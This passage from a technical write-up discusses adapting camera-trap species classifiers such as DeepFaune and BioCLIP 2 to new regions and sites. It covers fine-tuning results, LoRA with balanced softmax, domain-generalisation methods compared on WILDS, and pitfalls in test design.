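Fine-tuning DeepFaune on British photographs raised exact accuracy by over 30 points, but almost all of that gain came from new labels. DeepFaune has no separate labels for grey squirrels, rabbits or pheasants, so it could not get them exactly right. When broader labels also counted as correct, it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned versions on the full test. Its 0.8-point lead over v1.3 could easily be chance, since resampling whole contributors gives an interval from −1.6 to 2.7 points. DeepFaune had already been trained on European animals, so British photographs added little information about their appearance. A model from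 another continent might gain more.

The additional labels also created new errors. Version 1.2 labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species absent from the test, while DeepFaune made that mistake on six pictures. The newer starting model cut the number to 126. Both British versions also reported an animal in 848 of the 2,857 empty pictures, because the detector had wrongly detected one and the classifier has no label for "empty".

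The clearest warning is v1.2's performance on red squirrels. Its F1 score for them was 0.99 on held-out pictures from the training sites, but it labelled all three red squirrel pictures in MammalWeb as grey squirrels. Three pictures from one sequence are too few to estimate accuracy, but such a mistake would matter in a trap meant only for grey squirrels.

### How many local images

Training on a tenth of the British crops worked about as well as training on the full set. Accuracy on the broad standard was 88.7% with 4,270 crops, an average of about 150 per class, and 87.9% with all 42,719. Both figures are averages of three runs, and the difference is within the usual variation between runs. Training on the smaller set took 22 minutes.

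Fergus drew the smaller set at random from the whole collection, so it still covered many sites, and the result doesn't show that 150 pictures from a single camera would be enough. The average also hides differences between classes, because the subset kept the original proportions and rare species had fewer pictures. The starting model had already learned most of these animals, or close relatives, from continental photographs.

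Older networks needed more training pictures per class. *Standing on Open Shoulders* cites a Canadian study by Schneider and colleagues in which classes with fewer than 500 pictures averaged 75% recall but varied widely, while those with over 1,000 averaged 97%. It also cites Shahinfar and colleagues, who trained models on 10 to 1,000 pictures per class from Australia, Africa and North America and derived equations to estimate how many are needed for a given accuracy.

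Active learning can reduce the number of pictures people need to label. The program selects the pictures whose labels should improve it most, and a person labels those. Another study cited in the paper matched the best earlier accuracy on a collection of 3.2 million pictures after people had labelled only 14,100. For a team adapting a modern model, a few hundred pictures per species is a reasonable first target, but they should come from as many sites as possible and include look-alike species.

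### Adapting to one site over time

A park that keeps its cameras in place can use each month's labelled pictures to adapt its classifier for the next month. Jeon and colleagues found at 20 cameras that ordinary retraining on such pictures can make BioCLIP 2 worse, partly because the pictures are unevenly divided between species. Across the study's 546 cameras, the two most common species supplied about 71% of a camera's pictures on average, while the two rarest had about 49 pictures between them.

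Two changes to training reversed the result. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights W and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

new weights = W + B × A

For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights and a rank of 8, this means learning 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so the model has less room to memorise a few pictures. The other change, balanced softmax, multiplies each exponential by n_k, the number of training pictures of species k:

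loss = −log [n_y exp(s_y) / sum over species of n_k exp(s_k)]

Because the counts already account for how common each species is, the scores don't need to include that information. The program leaves out the counts when it classifies images, which has much the same effect as dividing by P(y) in the location formula.

With both changes, average per-species accuracy on the 20 cameras was 82.2%, about 6 points above the original model. Accuracy fell at five cameras and rose most, by almost 27 points, at two cameras where the original model had scored 62% and 56%. A model trained on all periods at each camera, including later ones, reached 90.4%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the remaining difference mainly to changes between periods, but the model trained on all periods also had more training pictures.

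These scores depend on two favourable conditions. The model chose only from species known to occur at the camera, and the test left out any species with fewer than ten pictures in a period. Jeon and colleagues removed each condition in turn at ten randomly chosen cameras. The longer list in the table contains all 1,096 classes in their data, and the rare species appear only in the test pictures.

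| Model | Local list, no rare species | List of 1,096 classes | Local list, rare species included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BioCLIP 2 | 82.5% | 37.8% | 73.1% |
| Adapted to earlier periods | 83.7% | 76.7% | 73.4% |
| Trained on all periods | 88.3% | 86.1% | 66.8% |

The original model lost 45 points when it had to choose from the full species list, so a perfect range filter would gain it roughly that much at these cameras. Adaptation recovered most of the loss because local training pictures also teach a model which species are likely there, but this makes the model less likely to recognise an unexpected one. The model trained on all periods did best on common species but worst when rare ones counted, scoring 6 points below the original.

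It's also hard to know when an update will help. Jeon and colleagues collected a set of periods, half of which were followed by an update that raised accuracy and half by one that lowered it. Deciding whether to update based on the model's confidence, or on how different the new pictures looked, gave the right answer only 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance.

### Broader data and training that ignores region

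Training on broader data makes a classifier more accurate before anyone has labelled a local picture. Over all 546 cameras, BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3% and ordinary CLIP 72.3%, both with the local species lists. This difference shows that training on organisms helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of geographic breadth, because the two models' training pictures differ in subject as well as place. The best direct evidence that breadth helps comes from MLWIC2, whose accuracy on outside pictures rose with each added dataset.

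Domain-generalisation methods try to get more from the same pictures. They divide the training set into groups, such as regions, cameras or years, and discourage the model from relying on features specific to one group. CORAL adds a penalty when the averages and correlations of the network's internal features differ between groups. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final layer is best in every group. Group DRO minimises the loss in whichever group is doing worst:

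minimise, over the weights, the largest average loss in any group

In the original *WILDS* tests from 2020, these methods rarely beat ordinary training.

| Training method | iWildCam, macro F1 at new cameras | FMoW, worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.0 | 32.3% |
| CORAL | 32.8 | 31.7% |
| Group DRO | 23.9 | 30.8% |
| IRM | 15.1 | 30.0% |

One likely reason is that regions differ in their species as well as their scenery. If one camera photographs mostly zebras and another mostly moose, making the features from the two cameras alike removes information the classifier needs to tell the two species apart.

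More recent results are better on both benchmarks, but they don't settle whether the three older methods help a modern network. The large CLIP model discussed earlier gained far more at new iWildCam cameras than CORAL did. The methods with the highest scores in the November 2026 comparison use a few unlabelled pictures from the target location to adapt to it. On present evidence, a developer should try a better pretrained network and some pictures from the target location before any of the three older methods.

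### Testing a classifier after a remedy

Testers should give a classifier with a range filter locations in the same form that users will supply. Some platforms blur the coordinates of sensitive species, and some users supply none, so testers should report accuracy with and without locations. iNaturalist reported 90.7% accuracy for version 2.16, but that figure probably includes location, since the image classifier alone had scored 75% a year earlier. Users who upload photographs without coordinates should expect lower accuracy.

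To test a filter for a region with few records, the tester has to withhold that region's records from the range model as well as its photographs from the classifier. The tester must also score vagrants, recent arrivals and garden plants separately, because they are too rare to affect the average.

Volunteers' labels can also make a filter look more accurate than it is. A reader who commented on iNaturalist's 2023 announcement doubted that anyone can reliably tell three species of Californian tree frog apart by appearance, yet nearly all the identifications match a published range map. If people name the frogs by location, a range model will match their labels whether or not the map is right. Only labels based on other evidence, such as DNA, can test whether the map is right.

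Fine-tuning on pictures from the target region makes it part of the source region, so the model then needs to be tested at new sites there. Fergus found that 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate test pictures from MammalWeb were exact copies of pictures in the British training collection, even though the two collections had different origins. The copies came from 25 of the 51 known contributors. He removed every sequence that contained a copy and reported the results for the other 26 contributors separately, but his check could not detect resized copies. He had also chosen the detector partly because it found more animals in this test set, which may have slightly favoured DeepFaune-UK.

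A model that adapts over time must be tested on pictures taken later than all those used to train it or choose its settings. At another 50 cameras, Jeon and colleagues raised accuracy from 79.8% to 83.7% by increasing the model's scores for species that were rare or absent in recent training pictures. They used the test pictures to choose the size of the increase, so 83.7% is an upper limit. A park would have to choose it from earlier months and would probably gain less.
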